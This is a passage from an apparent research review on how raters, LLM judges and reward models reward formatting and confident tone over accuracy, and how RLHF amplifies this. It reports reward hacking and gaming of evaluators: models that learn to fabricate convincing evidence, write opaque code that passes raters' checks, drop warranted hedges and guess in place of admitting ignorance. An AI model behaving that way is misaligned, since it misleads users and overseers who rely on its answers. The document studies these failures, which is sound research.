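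*Style Outweighs Substance* (2025) assembled a large collection of benchmarks to check whether the models that LLM judges prefer also do better on concrete tests, and found no correlation. The judges may be rewarding style, or they may be rewarding real merits that the benchmarks leave out, such as a helpful manner. *A Concise Agent is Less Expert* (2026), a review of research on chatbot style, takes the first view and cites the study as evidence that LLM judges often put pleasing answers ahead of factual ones.

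Reward models have the same weakness. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey of the ways models earn high scores without doing the task, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) propose a hypothesis that ties this to many other observations. A reward model combines truthfulness, tone, clarity and much else into one number, so very different answers can get the same score. Formatting and an authoritative tone often accompany the answers that judges approve, and a reward model picks them up easily. A model in training can also add headings to every answer far more easily than it can learn new facts, so it will tend to learn to add headings first. The hypothesis fits Singhal and colleagues' finding that the reward model turned judges' slight preference for longer answers into a strong one.

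Isolating the effect of formatting would require pairs like Soumik's padded ones, except that a program would add headings and bullets to one answer in each pair without changing its words. A second set could pair a formatted wrong answer with a plain correct one to measure how often layout outweighs correctness.

### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick for anyone to download. Its announcement advertised a score of 1417 on the Arena for "an experimental chat version" (quoted in Willison, 2025), but people who downloaded Maverick got a different version.

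Arena responded on 8 April by publishing more than 2,000 of the votes. It wrote that "Meta's interpretation of our policy did not match what we expect from model providers" and that Meta should have made clearer that the version had been customised "to optimize for human preference". The published battles showed consistently longer and more formatted answers, with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder (2025).

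According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, Meta told The Verge that it experiments with all kinds of versions and had optimised this one for chat. Heise adds that Arena's rules did not forbid customised models and that Meta had labelled the entry "Experimental". Readers could not tell from the label that the score belonged to a different model from the one they could download.

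Arena then added the released version, which ranked below older models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, according to AINews. Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reproduces a user's post of 11 April that ranks it 32nd.

The experimental version did well in rankings that did not control for style. In July 2025 LMArena released a large set of votes, which it later used as an example when it published its ranking software. The experimental version came ninth in the basic ranking of those votes, without style control (LMArena's *Arena-Rank*). When LMArena controlled for style and tone, the experimental version and Grok-3 dropped, while the more subdued Claude 3.7 rose.

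This is one of the closest cases to a natural experiment on tuning a model for approval, because two Meta models with the same name landed far apart on a leaderboard built from votes. But Meta did not publish exactly what it changed, so the gap can't be attributed to formatting alone, and nobody compared how often the two versions were right. The experimental version may have been just as accurate and more fun to talk to. Even so, its score of 1417 misled anyone who read it as a measure of the downloadable model's knowledge. Under its current policy, updated in April 2026, Arena removes a model from the leaderboard if the public version differs from the one it tested before release.

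### When a preference for formatting is a mistake

Formatting often helps. Numbered steps make a repair easier to follow, and a table makes three phone contracts easier to compare. A rater who prefers the formatted answer because she found what she needed sooner has judged well, and training that preference out of a model would make the model worse. The same is true of plain, readable prose. The preference becomes a mistake only when raters judge the layout instead of whether the answer is correct.

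An invented example shows when a preference for formatting works against accuracy. Voters compare two answers to a question about the capital of Kazakhstan. The wrong answer gives Almaty, and its heading and bullets add 0.25 to its score on the Bradley–Terry scale. The right answer gives Astana in one unformatted line. For a voter who knows the capital, correctness adds 2.0, so the Astana answer leads by 1.75 and wins about 85% of the time. For a voter who doesn't know, correctness adds nothing, so the Astana answer trails by 0.25 and wins about 44% of the time. Both voters like formatting equally, but it lowers the first voter's accuracy only slightly and leads the second to choose the wrong answer more often than not.

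Layout is probably less than half of what people value in a chatbot. Caoui, an economist at the University of Toronto who studied demand for language models, estimates that improvements in model intelligence account for 61% of the average user's gain in welfare, and 71% for coding. The rest may come from things other than style. The higher share for coding makes sense, because users can tell when a program doesn't run, however tidily the chatbot has laid it out.

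## Preference for confident answers and the penalty for hedging

People who ask for advice on a subject they don't know often assume that a confident adviser is a knowledgeable one. Psychologists, among them Price and Stone in a 2004 paper, call this the confidence heuristic. Like trust in fluent prose, it fails with a language model, which can write the false sentence "The capital of Kazakhstan is Almaty" in the same tone as "The capital of France is Paris".

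Judges could favour confident answers because they like certainty or because they dislike doubt. If they like certainty, they should prefer "I'm sure it's Astana" to the plain statement "It's Astana", and if they dislike doubt, they should prefer the plain statement to "I think it's Astana". A test that only compares "I'm sure" with "I think" can't separate the two explanations, because "I'm sure" should win under both. Training on the first preference would teach a model to add assurances, which a wary reader might notice, while training on the second would teach it to leave out warnings, which readers wouldn't know were missing.

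### Assertive answers and missed errors

Hosking and colleagues varied the tone of 1,500 answers by giving five language models hidden instructions. One told the model to sound cautious and uncertain, as if it were unfamiliar with the topic, and another told it to sound authoritative and persuasive, as if it were very knowledgeable. The models summarized news articles, described products and answered "how to" questions. One group of crowdworkers rated the quality of each answer from 1 to 5, a second group marked errors, and a third rated how assertive the answer was. The researchers asked the second group to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. To estimate the true error rates, they also labelled 300 answers themselves for each type of error.

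The table gives the share of answers with an error according to each set of labels, excluding refusals. An inconsistent answer misrepresents something in the request, such as the article it was supposed to summarize.

| Hidden instruction | Factual errors, crowdworkers | Factual errors, researchers | Inconsistency, crowdworkers | Inconsistency, researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
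| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Sound authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

Hosking and colleagues found that crowdworkers missed most of the factual errors in ordinary answers and nearly all of them in authoritative ones. By the researchers' count, the authoritative answers were wrong about twice as often as the uncertain ones, but the crowdworkers thought the uncertain answers were the least accurate. The researchers also noticed that the uncertain answers tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be false.

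The researchers' percentages come from small samples. They labelled 300 answers across five kinds of instruction (the other two varied the complexity of the language), about 60 for each, so 12.5% represents six or seven errors. They also knew what they were looking for, and they acknowledge that their labels aren't strictly unbiased. But the crowdworkers labelled far more answers, and their results followed the same pattern when the team ignored the instructions and grouped answers by people's ratings of their assertiveness.

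An earlier experiment by the same team suggests one reason why raters miss so much even when they are allowed to use Google. As a check, the team occasionally showed raters an answer to a completely different question. Raters correctly called it irrelevant, but they also marked it as less factual, although the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the request. The researchers suspect that raters form an early impression of an answer and let it influence the rest of their labels. A confident tone could similarly create a good impression.

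Assertiveness also correlated with higher quality ratings (0.68). The uncertain answers got the worst ratings, and the authoritative ones got slightly better ratings than answers written without any instruction. The penalty for sounding uncertain therefore seems to have been larger than the benefit of sounding authoritative, though the experiment doesn't isolate tone, because the instruction could also change what an answer said. For example, one model that had been told to sound uncertain was asked how to make sloe gin, a liqueur flavoured with berries. It replied that it didn't know much about sloe gin and offered to explain regular gin instead.

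### What a refusal cost

In the earlier experiment, on 900 answers, Hosking and colleagues measured how much each type of error lowers the overall quality score. One group of crowdworkers marked ten types of error, and a different group rated quality from 1 to 5. The researchers then fitted a regression that predicts the quality score from the errors. Each error's weight is the expected drop in score, in points, when an answer contains that error.

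Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score the most. Factual errors and inconsistency lowered it much less. Part of the explanation must be that anyone can see a refusal, whereas a false claim lowers the score only if a rater notices it. When several raters labelled the same answer, their agreement was 0.94 for refusals and 0.64 for factual errors, where 1 is perfect agreement.

Refusals in this experiment include any answer that turns down a reasonable request, even out of excessive caution, so the category is broader than abstention. In the later experiment Llama 2, a Meta model, answered the question about sloe gin by warning that making it at home might not be legal, and a user could reasonably rate that answer lower. But "I don't know" would also count as a refusal, so raters who penalize refusals more than falsehoods encourage models to guess. The instruction to sound uncertain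 also raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%, so a model that becomes more cautious may be rated lower both for its tone and for the questions it declines.

### Hedges in preference pairs and reward scores

*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) traced the penalty for hedging through the stages of RLHF. It first tested an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project on 183 questions of the form "What is the capital of X?", each followed by the beginning of a reply, such as "I think it's", with no city named. Average scores were 4.03 for plain statements, 0.82 for expressions of certainty (strengtheners) and −1.86 for expressions of uncertainty (weakeners).

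Since the replies contained no answers, the differences in score can only come from the wording. The model didn't reward certainty as such, because "I'm certain it's" scored well below "It's". If scores this far apart described real judges, then under the Bradley–Terry formula those judges would pick the plain statement over the hedged one more than 99% of the time. But half a sentence is an odd thing to score, and the model had learned from judgments of whole answers.

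The team then looked for the same preference in the reward model's training data, which came from four collections of preference pairs. Weakeners appeared in 5.02% of rejected answers and 4.47% of chosen ones, and strengtheners in 2.95% of rejected answers and 2.72% of chosen ones. When only one answer in a pair had a marker, judges chose the plain one about 9% more often, whichever kind of marker the other had. When one answer had a strengthener and the other a weakener, judges chose the one with the weakener 8% less often.

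Zhou and colleagues conclude that people are biased against uncertainty but not in favour of certainty. The lack of a bias towards certainty is well supported, since raters preferred plain statements to those with strengtheners. The claimed bias against uncertainty needs a qualification, because plain answers had the same 9% advantage over answers with either kind of marker, and only the direct comparison between markers shows that raters preferred assurance to doubt. The preference is also small, but a difference of a few percent in the pairs became a gap of almost six points in the reward model, much as happened with length in the WebGPT data.

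Another objection is that hedged answers may be worse, and the same study provides evidence for this. It tested nine chat models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic on 284 multiple-choice questions, using 49 prompts, most of which asked the model to show how certain it was. Answers with strengtheners were right 53% of the time and answers with weakeners 32%, compared with 25% for guessing. A rater who knew nothing about the subject would therefore have been right more often by marking down every hedged answer than by ignoring the hedges.

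This makes the preference pairs hard to interpret, since it is unclear whether judges disliked the hedge or the answer attached to it. It also shows how a reasonable habit among raters could do harm in training. If raters mark down a hedged answer because hedged answers are usually wrong, the model can avoid the penalty by learning more or by dropping the hedge. Dropping the hedge is much easier, but it removes the wording that distinguished answers likely to be wrong.

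The models Zhou and colleagues tested already hedged very little, with only 5% of their answers containing any marker of certainty or uncertainty when the prompt didn't ask for one. When prompts did ask, the models expressed certainty more often than uncertainty, and they did so in 17% of all wrong answers.

To find out where this began, the team compared models at different stages of training. The original GPT-3 model and a version trained only on example answers both used more weakeners than strengtheners, while the version trained with RLHF used more strengtheners. Meta's LLaMA-2 models showed the same reversal between the base model and the chat version. The LLaMA-2 comparison can't separate the effect of RLHF from that of the earlier training on examples, so most of the evidence about RLHF comes from the GPT-3 sequence, a single family of models from 2020 to 2022. The reward model and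 the preference pairs both favoured plain statements over strengtheners, so neither explains why RLHF would have increased strengtheners. However, OpenAI and Meta trained on their own data, whose judges may have had different preferences.

### How people read a plain statement

If raters prefer answers without markers, it matters how readers interpret those answers. Zhou and colleagues tested this with a trivia game about the capitals of countries that few people know. Players saw only the opening words of a reply from an imaginary assistant called Marvin, then chose whether to rely on Marvin's answer or look it up later, so their choices depended on the phrasing. The 25 players were all in the United States, and each saw 106 questions.

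They relied on strengtheners 89% of the time, on plain statements 86% and on weakeners 10%. An answer with no marker therefore worked almost exactly like a claim of certainty. The individual phrases varied widely:

| Marvin's opening words | Share of players who relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I know it's" | 100% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I think it's" | 44% |
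| "Maybe it's" | 16% |
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |

Each of the 25 players accounts for four percentage points, so small differences between phrases mean little. The broad order is as expected, except perhaps that "I think it's" split the players almost evenly. Some evidently took it as a sign of doubt and others as a figure of speech.

Three further versions of the game let players learn from experience. New groups of 25 played 50 rounds, saw a full answer each time, and found out after each round whether they had chosen well. Relying on a right answer earned a point, relying on a wrong one lost a point, and looking up the answer scored nothing. Marvin's wrong answers always named the country's largest city other than the capital, as in the Almaty example.

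When Marvin sounded confident only about right answers and hedged only wrong ones, players soon relied on nearly all the confident answers and almost none of the hedged ones, and 97% of their decisions were correct. In another version, Marvin gave five confident wrong answers during the first 20 rounds, and players relied on those answers 73% of the time. Marvin's confidence matched its accuracy again in the last 30 rounds, but only 86% of players' decisions in those rounds were correct. Players who had instead seen Marvin hedge five right answers recovered completely, with 98% of their decisions correct in the last 30 rounds.

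Accurate markers clearly helped people, and overconfidence did more lasting damage than underconfidence. However, the sample was small, the researchers removed the worst-performing fifth of players as likely spammers, and real users seldom learn so quickly whether an answer was right. Without that feedback, users have no reason to stop assuming that an unhedged answer is certain.

### Language models grading hedged answers

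Separating a dislike of hedges from a dislike of wrong answers requires adding a hedge and changing nothing else. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced EMBER, a benchmark that does this for LLM judges. It starts from 2,000 answers to factual questions that people had already marked right or wrong. GPT-4o rewrote each answer to include a strengthener or a weakener, using the phrases Zhou and colleagues had found to be most common, and human annotators checked the results. Each judge saw the question, a reference answer and an answer to grade as correct or incorrect.

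The table covers the 1,000 answers that GPT-4 wrote, of which 844 were right and 156 wrong. Each figure is the share of answers that the judge graded correctly.

| Judge | Right answers, plain | Right answers, hedged | Wrong answers, plain | Wrong answers, hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B (Meta) | 95.0% | 47.8% | 46.8% | 87.2% |
| Llama-3-70B (Meta) | 94.8% | 91.8% | 67.9% | 76.2% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo (OpenAI) | 82.6% | 77.4% | 85.3% | 89.8% |
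| GPT-4-turbo (OpenAI) | 86.5% | 88.5% | 91.7% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 92.7% | 73.7% | 82.1% | 88.6% |

As a judge, Llama-3-8B marked more than half of the right answers wrong when they contained a hedge, even though it was given the correct answer. Hedges made it more likely to mark any answer incorrect, which also explains its apparent improvement on wrong answers.

The team concluded that larger models resist this better, and the two Llama models fit that pattern. GPT-4o fits it less well, since it lost 19 points on hedged right answers while the older GPT-4-turbo lost none. On the other 1,000 answers, which came from Microsoft's Bing chatbot, GPT-4o lost only 6.6 points. The penalty therefore depends on both the judge and the answers, so a figure for one judge or set of answers is a poor guide to another. Strengtheners also lowered the scores of right answers for most judges, but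 usually by far less than hedges did, and plain statements did best, as they did with the reward model.

### Choosing an answer and checking one

Hedges had almost no effect on the accuracy of people who did the same grading task. Nine annotators, in three groups of three, graded answers from EMBER against the reference, with each group given 100 answers of one type. They correctly graded 87.3% of the plain answers, 87.3% of those with strengtheners and 87.0% of the hedged ones.

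This is compatible with the evidence that people mark down hedges, because the two groups of raters had different tasks. The EMBER annotators had a narrow question and a reference answer to check against. An annotator who sees "I'm not sure, but it's Astana" next to the reference "Astana" only has to see that the names match. The judges who produced the preference pairs had to decide which answer was better, generally without a reference. "Better" can fairly include how useful or reassuring an answer is, so the hedge becomes part of what they are judging. It is also the easiest clue for them to use in guessing whether the answer is right.

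The raters who marked errors in Hosking's study fall in between. They had a narrow factual question but had to find the evidence themselves, and tone still swayed them. So a factual question alone may not protect raters. They also need an answer to compare with, or the time and motivation to find one.

The results for Llama-3-70B, which EMBER tested as a judge in three tasks, support this explanation. When grading against a reference, it lost 3 points if right answers from GPT-4 contained a hedge. In the second task, it had to pick the right one of two answers to the same instruction without a reference. It chose correctly 88.5% of the time when neither answer had a marker and 72.0% when only the right one hedged, a loss of 16.5 points. In the third task, it compared answers from GPT-4o and the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo, where both, one or neither might be correct. GPT-4o won 58.6% of the comparisons,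 but only 22.8% after EMBER added hedges to its answers and left the other model's unchanged.

The three tasks used different questions, so the losses aren't strictly comparable, but they grow as the judge gets less information about the correct answer. The last result is the most worrying for leaderboards, because the better model lost by a wide margin even though the facts in its answers hadn't changed. Newer and larger judges were less affected on the second task. GPT-4o fell from 93.3% to 88.3%, and GPT-4-turbo, which had shown no penalty when grading, fell from 92.9% to 86.3%.

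These results don't prove that people behave the same way. The human test was small and covered only grading against a reference. The researchers left out pairwise choices because annotators' own knowledge would have varied, but raters' knowledge also varies when they make real comparisons.

### Reward models and judges in 2026

The OpenAssistant reward model dates from 2023, and developers have since built much better ones. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested it alongside four newer models, including the top model in a leading public ranking. Unlike Zhou and colleagues, they scored complete answers. The plain version read "The answer is" followed by the answer, and the hedged version began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think".

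They also stated what a good reward model ought to do. It should rank the four possible answers in this order:

1. right and plain
2. right and hedged
3. wrong and hedged
4. wrong and plain

Under this order, a judge who prefers a plain right answer to a hedged right one makes no mistake, because the user is better off without needless doubt. The penalty for hedging works against accuracy when a plain wrong answer beats a hedged right one, as when "The capital of Kazakhstan is Almaty" beats "I think it's Astana". It also does harm when a plain wrong answer beats the same answer with a warning.

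The table shows how often each reward model scored the hedged right answer above the plain wrong one. Random choice would give 50%. The last column shows how many percentage points the hedge took off the model's accuracy, averaged over the four tests.

| Reward model | School mathematics | Academic subjects | Trivia with plausible wrong answers | Mixed reasoning tasks | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
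| OpenAssistant (the older model) | 32.0% | 46.0% | 40.1% | 42.3% | 9.4 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 25.4% | 30.9% | 24.4% | 31.7% | 30.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 47.1% | 55.6% | 62.8% | 46.7% | 23.1 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 35.1% | 56.8% | 77.7% | 38.6% | 22.6 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 26.5% | 46.3% | 66.8% | 43.0% | 27.1 |

In 15 of the 20 combinations, the unhedged wrong answer won more often than the hedged right one. The average loss was 22.6 points. The older model lost least, but only because its score was already low. In a related test by the same team, it could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones in mathematics, even without hedges.

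Hedging a wrong answer generally did not raise its score. In mathematics, the four newer models scored the plain wrong answer above the hedged version at least 94% of the time. The one exception was in trivia, where the AllenAI model scored the hedged version of a wrong answer higher 63% of the time.

Penalizing hedges might be defensible if a reward model did so only on questions where it could pick out the right answer. Fein and colleagues checked this by splitting the questions according to whether the model could do so when neither option was hedged. The split made little difference for the top-ranked model, Skywork-Llama-8B. Depending on the test, it preferred the plain version of the right answer to the hedged one in 93% to 100% of cases where it could pick out the right answer, and in 87% to 100% of cases where it couldn't.

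The developers of the newer reward models chose training data to remove the preference for long answers. On the mathematics questions they overcorrected, and long correct answers scored lower than short ones. The newer models still penalized expressions of doubt. These are fairly small open models, with at most 8 billion parameters, and the companies behind the best-known chatbots don't publish their reward models. But on the available evidence, this penalty has persisted in reward models from 2023 to 2026.

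Evidence that reward models also favour certainty comes from tests that use a stated confidence level instead of a phrase. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) found that the reward models used in RLHF favoured high confidence scores regardless of answer quality, and that RLHF led models to overstate their confidence. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), which reviews this work, reports that the reward rose when a higher confidence score followed an otherwise identical answer.

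Fein and colleagues repeated the test with the labels "low", "medium" and "high". A calibrated reward model would favour "high" on the questions it gets right and a lower label on the ones it gets wrong, so the label it favours would correlate with its accuracy. The best correlation was 0.35 and the worst was zero. However, comparing a high label with a low one has the same problem as comparing "I'm sure" with "I think". The high label could win because judges like certainty or because the low label puts them off. Only adding a version with no label would distinguish these explanations, and where researchers have included a plain version, it has usually won.

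Researchers still treat it as an open question whether LLM judges penalize hedging. In *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of twelve biases, including a preference for assertive answers, with 500 pairs for each. To separate errors made because a judge doesn't know the answer from verdicts changed by tone, they counted only pairs that the judge had decided correctly before they added the bias. They tested 18 judges, including seven reward models, and found significant biases that differed from judge to judge. This finding covers all twelve biases together, so it doesn't show how heavily any particular judge penalizes hedging.

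*The Judge Can Debias Itself* (October 2026) uses a harder test. A language model rewrites the right and wrong answers to 500 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around popular misconceptions. It makes the wrong answer assertive, with phrases like "It is definitively established that", and the right answer uncertain, with phrases like "It is possible that". The judge passes if it still prefers the right answer. Because both answers change at once, a failure doesn't show whether the judge favors confidence or penalizes hedging. The rewriting also changes the claims themselves. "It is possible that Astana is the capital" is a weaker claim than "Astana is the capital", so a strict judge could fairly mark it down.

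### Hedging to avoid being wrong

Developers sometimes penalize hedges on purpose. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) describes a method for training models to write accurate captions for images, in which a judge compares the claims in each caption. A model can game such a judge by hedging everything, since "possibly a dog or a wolf" is hard to mark wrong. The designers therefore reduce the reward for captions with too many hedges:

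reward × e^(−0.1 × excess hedges)

A program counts the hedging phrases in the caption and subtracts an allowance that grows with the caption's length, so occasional hedges don't reduce the reward. One hedge over the allowance reduces the reward to about 90% of its full value, and five reduce it to about 61%.

This rule counts hedges regardless of whether they are warranted. A caption of a blurred photograph may need six hedges and a caption of a clear one may need none, but an allowance based on length doesn't account for this difference. The concern behind the rule is still legitimate. If every answer begins with "I'm not sure", the phrase carries no information and the user has to check everything. A model that hedged indiscriminately would deserve lower ratings than one that hedged only when it was unsure.

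Whether hedging helps users depends on which answers are hedged. In an experiment in *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026), hedging only the wrong answers cut the share of them that users accepted from 59% to 34% and barely affected acceptance of correct ones. When the model decided where to hedge, it also flagged some correct answers, and the drop in acceptance of the wrong answers it flagged was smaller and not statistically significant. A judge who can't check the answers can't tell these two kinds of hedging apart and will give both the same score.

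## When approval tracks truth, and how training weakens the link

A rater who can't check an answer can judge it by how confident it sounds, and this works as long as writers sound more confident when they are right. Suppose a writer answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. He sounds confident on 48 of the right answers and 12 of the wrong ones, and hedges on the rest. Then 80% of his confident answers are right, compared with 30% of his hedged ones. A rater who knows nothing about the subject, but approves every confident answer and rejects every hedged one, will judge 76 of the 100 correctly, approving 48 right answers and rejecting 28 wrong ones.

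Chatbots have given raters some grounds for this habit, as the tests by Zhou, Hwang and colleagues showed.

If training then makes the writer sound confident every time, he still gets 60 answers right, but a confident answer from him is now right only 60% of the time. That is the same as his overall accuracy, so his tone no longer helps the rater pick out the right answers. If she keeps approving every confident answer, she approves all 100 instead of 60, and she judges only 60 correctly instead of 76. Telling her about the training would stop her from trusting his tone, but she would still have lost the warning she used to get from his 40 hedged answers.

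### When a guess earns more than "I don't know"

The rater's limits also determine whether it pays to admit ignorance. The following model is only illustrative. It assumes that she gives every right answer 1 point and notices a wrong answer with probability d, the error-detection rate. A wrong answer earns 0 if she notices the error and the full 1 point if she doesn't. An abstention earns a, somewhere between 0 and 1. If the chance that a guess is right is p, then on average it earns

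p + (1 − p)(1 − d) = 1 − d(1 − p)

Guessing beats abstaining when this is more than a, which means when

p > 1 − (1 − a)/d

If she notices every error, d is 1 and the threshold is a. With half a point for "I don't know", guessing then scores higher on average only when the guess is more likely right than wrong. If she notices 40% of errors, the threshold is 1 − 0.5/0.4, or −0.25. Every probability is above that, so guessing always scores higher on average. Even a guess that is certain to be wrong earns 0.6 on average, against 0.5 for an honest "I don't know".

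The table gives the probability of being right above which a guess pays.

| Errors the rater notices (d) | "I don't know" earns 0.2 | "I don't know" earns 0.5 | "I don't know" earns 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| 80% | always pays | 37.5% | 87.5% |
| 60% | always pays | 17% | 83% |
| 40% | always pays | always pays | 75% |

If raters detect 40% of errors, a confidence threshold of 75% would require them to give "I don't know" 90% of the approval they give a right answer. That seems unlikely, since refusals lowered quality ratings more than any other fault in the study by Hosking and colleagues. Crowdworkers in that study also reported only about a fifth as many factual errors in ordinary answers as the researchers did, which suggests a detection rate of about 20% at best. At that rate, "I don't know" would have to get about 80% of the approval given to a right answer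 before it could ever beat a guess.

The model treats d as fixed, although raters miss more errors in assertive answers. It also gives right answers full marks regardless of style. Because of both simplifications, the score it predicts for guesses in a confident tone is probably too low.

### Where approval is a good enough guide

Approval tracks truth closely when raters notice most errors and penalize the ones they notice. To notice them, raters need errors that are easy to check, knowledge of the subject, and the time and sources to look things up. Raters who are themselves harmed by mistakes have a reason to check, and they may give a bad answer a negative score. In the model with d = 0.4 and a = 0.5, guessing always has a higher expected score than abstaining if a noticed error earns nothing. If a noticed error loses a point, guessing has the higher expected score only when the answer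 is more than 37.5% likely to be right.

The last condition is that developers haven't trained the model too hard on judgments like hers. That training can make its answers harder to judge, as happened with the writer in the first example, who was easy to judge until somebody trained him to sound confident.

Suppose an accountant asks a chatbot for a spreadsheet formula that calculates the tax on each invoice. She knows the tax rules and has time to test the formula on last year's invoices, whose totals she already has. She also has a reason to check, because her client will complain if the figures are wrong. Her approval will depend almost entirely on whether the formula works, however polished the explanation that comes with it.

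A visitor to Arena who asks whether two medicines are safe to take together probably can't tell a right answer from a wrong one, and he votes within a minute or so. A wrong answer could seriously harm him, but only after he has voted. His vote is still good evidence of which answer he found clearer or more reassuring. Developers also tune models to win such votes, as Meta did with its experimental Llama 4 Maverick.

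Most uses lie between the two. An error in code is easy to catch if it crashes the program, but hard to catch if it makes the program return a plausible wrong number once a month.

### Training against raters with little time

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested whether these conditions hold for raters who are competent, paid and equipped to check answers. It measured how often they approved wrong answers before and after the models' RLHF training. The study used two 7-billion-parameter language models, small even for 2024, and two tasks with known correct answers.

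In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Several people working without a time limit had already determined the right answer. The team recruited 35 experienced readers, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, and gave them three minutes per question. The readers could consult the passages, but these averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people a quarter of an hour to read. They earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for an incorrect one.

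In the programming task, the model wrote Python programs, which counted as correct if they passed every benchmark test, an average of 34 per problem. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could write and run their own tests.

The team ran RLHF on the reading task twice, once with a reward model trained on people's judgments of such arguments and once with one trained on Arena votes. For programming, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model. In a pilot study, raters wrote about 2.4 simple tests per program, so the team imitated them by giving a reward of 1 to any program that passed the two easiest tests.

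Correctness barely changed in any of the three runs, but approval rose. The table also gives d, calculated from the raters' false approvals, and the guessing threshold if an abstention had earned 0.5. The 0.5 is an assumption, because the models in the experiment had to answer.

| | Reading, reward from verdicts on arguments | Reading, reward from Arena votes | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in human approval, percentage points | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
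| Wrong answers that raters approved, before RLHF | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| Wrong answers that raters approved, after RLHF | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |
| Detection rate d, before and after | 0.59, 0.35 | 0.53, 0.30 | 0.70, 0.52 |
| Guessing threshold, before and after | 15%, always pays | 6%, always pays | 29%, 4% |

In the reading task, raters chose between two answers, so guessing at random would have caught half of the errors. They caught slightly more than half before the model was trained, and far fewer than half afterward.

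Laziness doesn't seem to explain why raters made more mistakes after the model was trained. They used their full three minutes on the reading questions both before and after training. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. A few gullible people can't account for the increase either, because 71% to 90% of raters, depending on the run, made more mistakes.

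Wen and colleagues read the raters' comments to find out what training had changed. Both versions of the reading model made up evidence, but the trained version's was more convincing, and it no longer switched sides halfway through an argument. The trained programming model wrote tangled code with fewer separate functions, so raters gave up on reading it and relied on their tests. In one case, its program passed every test the rater tried but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but often failed the first test a rater wrote.

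As a comparison, the team trained the models on the answer keys themselves. Correctness improved, and false approvals rose far less than with the imperfect rewards. On the reading task, although the models became more accurate, human approval rose little or even fell, because the reward depended only on the choice of answer and the arguments stayed unconvincing.

### The dispute over the experiment

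Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, set out to build on this experiment and found serious problems in its code. During training, the software cut each passage off after a few hundred tokens. In 86% to 88% of cases, GPT-4o judged that the remaining text wasn't enough to answer the question. The reward models never saw the passage, so they could only reward arguments that sounded good. The reading model had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and when the critics ran the original code, it ended up choosing the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

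They then fixed the setup for the run that used Arena votes. They gave both models the full passage, which required a newer model that could read texts of that length, and had the model reason before answering instead of after. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. In the original run it had stayed close to chance (50%).

The critics also tried a version that kept the newer model and the new prompts but truncated the passages again. Accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. So the original pattern depended on details other than the missing text, and the critics couldn't afford the further runs needed to identify them.

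An earlier version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from Wen's team. They argued that many developers truncate texts and that the missing passage imitated real supervision, in which people have no time to check long documents. They said they had built the flawed reward on purpose but had never rewarded or prompted the model to deceive anyone. The critics object that the original paper mentions neither choice and presents the setup as standard practice.

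The critics are right that the experiment doesn't show what a well-built RLHF pipeline does. But they did not rerun the human study, and its raters had the passage in front of them, so the drop in their detection rate is a real measurement. The study supports a narrower conclusion, that when a reward can't detect correctness, training makes a model more persuasive and people with three minutes to check catch fewer of its errors. In the repaired run, accuracy rose once the reward model could compare the argument with the text, which supports the claim that the reward's inability to detect correctness mattered. Nobody has tested whether raters would catch more or fewer of the repaired model's remaining errors.

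The programming result is less vulnerable to this criticism. Truncation affected only about a third of the problems, and the critics wrote that they would be somewhat surprised if their objections explained most of the effect. They also agree that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar pattern. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses received the top rating, an increase of 48%, but misleading language also became more common. On a set of political questions, weasel words rose by about 9.8% and paltering (misleading people with true statements) by 4.1%. Unlike Wen's figures, these two measure wording, not how often anyone believed something false as a result.

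### How a small bonus becomes a large habit

Raters' preferences for length and confidence are often slight, as the earlier measurements showed. But even a slight preference can lead a model to write long, confident answers almost every time, because training reinforces whatever raises the score.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how this happens. If training reaches the best possible trade-off between the score and the drift penalty, whose size is β, the new probability of each answer is proportional to

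p_start × e^(score/β)

Suppose two versions of an answer differ only in tone, and the confident one scores higher by a small bonus b. Training then multiplies the odds of the confident version by e^(b/β), where β is the drift penalty. A smaller β gives a larger multiplier.

The writer from the first example starts out sounding confident on 80% of the questions he gets right and 30% of those he gets wrong. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a judge whose bonus for confidence is 0.1 would pick the confident version of two otherwise identical answers 52.5% of the time, a bias that would be hard to detect in a small sample. The table shows the effect of training on this bias if the facts in his answers stay the same.

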